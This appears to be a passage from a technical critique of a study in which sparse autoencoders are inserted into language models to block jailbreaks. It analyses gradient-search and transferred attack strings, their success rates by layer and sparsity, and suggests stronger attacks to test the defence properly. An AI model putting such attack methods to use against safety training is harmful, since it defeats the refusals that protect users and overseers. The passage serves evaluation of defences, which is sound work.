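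The search-based attack is an even weaker test of the defence. On four of the six undefended models, it succeeded less often than the plain request, so a further drop in its success rate with the defence added is little evidence that the defence works.

### Signs of a stalled search

Saiyed and colleagues say that the robustness does not come from gradient masking, because the attacker can differentiate through the autoencoder. But a gradient can be computable and still uninformative, as k-winners-take-all showed. Their formulas describe a ReLU encoder, but the Gemma autoencoders come from the same public collection that Li, Srinivas and colleagues describe as using JumpReLU. With JumpReLU, the gradient contains no information about a feature just below its threshold. The attack can partly compensate, because it uses gradients only to shortlist replacements and then runs the model on each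 candidate.

Their measurements suggest that the search stalled. On LLaMA 8B, the similarity between the gradients of successive steps was 0.80 with the autoencoder and 0.50 without it, which they describe as stagnation. The attack's loss was also higher, at 1.08 instead of 0.82. They attribute this to a bottleneck that leaves the attacker fewer useful directions. But the loss would also be higher if harmful strings were still plentiful and the search could not find them. The success of transferred attacks on both LLaMA models favours this explanation, because strings computed without knowledge of the autoencoder worked better than strings fitted to it.

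A longer search supports the same conclusion. Saiyed and colleagues extended the attack from 500 to 1,500 steps for 50 requests. Strings computed on the defended LLaMA 8B then succeeded on the undefended version 64% of the time, up from 24%, so the search was far from finished at 500 steps. The researchers do not report how often these improved strings succeeded on the defended model, which would test the defence. The extra steps did not help strings computed on the undefended model succeed on the defended one, but those attacks were transferred, so they are not a direct test.

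Saiyed and colleagues also report that attack strings from different models activate similar features, with an average overlap of 0.36 between them and 0.09 between attack strings and random text. They infer that attacks converge on a shared set of features, which the autoencoder disrupts. But random texts overlap with each other by 0.33, so although attack strings clearly differ from random text, they are hardly more similar to each other than random texts are.

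For a stronger test, an attacker could apply the identity-function method of Athalye and colleagues to the autoencoder. The search could also start from the best transferred string and run until the loss stops falling.

### Sparser codes and earlier layers

Saiyed and colleagues found that sparser codes blocked more transferred attacks. Attacks computed on the undefended Gemma 9B succeeded against the defended model 0.9% of the time with 11 active features, 3.2% with 36, 14.4% with 68, 15.6% with 138 and 21.2% with 310. On LLaMA 8B, the rate rose from 0.5% with 32 active features to 2.3% with 256.

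They interpret the trend as evidence that stronger compression disrupts the attack. But a sparser code also reconstructs the activations less accurately, which makes the defended model less like the one the attacker used, and attacks transfer poorly between dissimilar models. Adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error would help distinguish the two explanations. The trend is not evidence of robustness to attacks designed directly against the defended model.

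The choice of layer mattered even more. In Gemma 9B, transferred attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with the autoencoder at layer 5, 13.9% at layer 20 and 51.4% at layer 35. In a seventh model, Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 0% at layer 7 but 59.6% at layer 23, no better than the 58.8% without a defence.

Inserting the autoencoder at an early layer made the defended model more likely to comply with plain harmful requests. It complied with 12.2% of them with the autoencoder at layer 5 of Gemma 9B, compared with 1.8% at layer 19 in the main experiment. At layer 5, plain requests therefore succeeded more than ten times as often as the transferred attack, whose 0.9% success rate greatly understates the risk. Saiyed and colleagues recommend middle layers as a compromise.

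Inserting an autoencoder can also enlarge small changes in the activations. In the top-k autoencoders that Li studied, the features that enter or leave a code typically change the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation vector changed. This does no harm in the unmodified model, because the reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess. A defence that passes on only the reconstruction discards the error, so nothing cancels the excess.

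### Refusals, harm and ordinary use

Saiyed and colleagues also collected 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts that were not tailored to the models, and scored the answers with three automatic judges. The table gives average success rates.

| Judge | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard classifier | 44.8% | 41.4% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 96.0% | 96.9% |

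The confidence intervals overlap for all three judges, so even the largest difference is uncertain. The last judge counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and by that measure the defended models refused no more often than the undefended ones. If the drop under the HarmBench classifier is real, the answers became less harmful without becoming refusals. A model that became worse at answering questions in general would produce the same pattern.

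Such a loss is plausible because the public autoencoders that Li measured left 6% to 22% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and inserting an autoencoder keeps that part from reaching any later layer. Saiyed and colleagues judged clean behaviour by the response to plain harmful requests and did not report accuracy on ordinary tasks, so their results do not show whether the model became safer or merely less capable.
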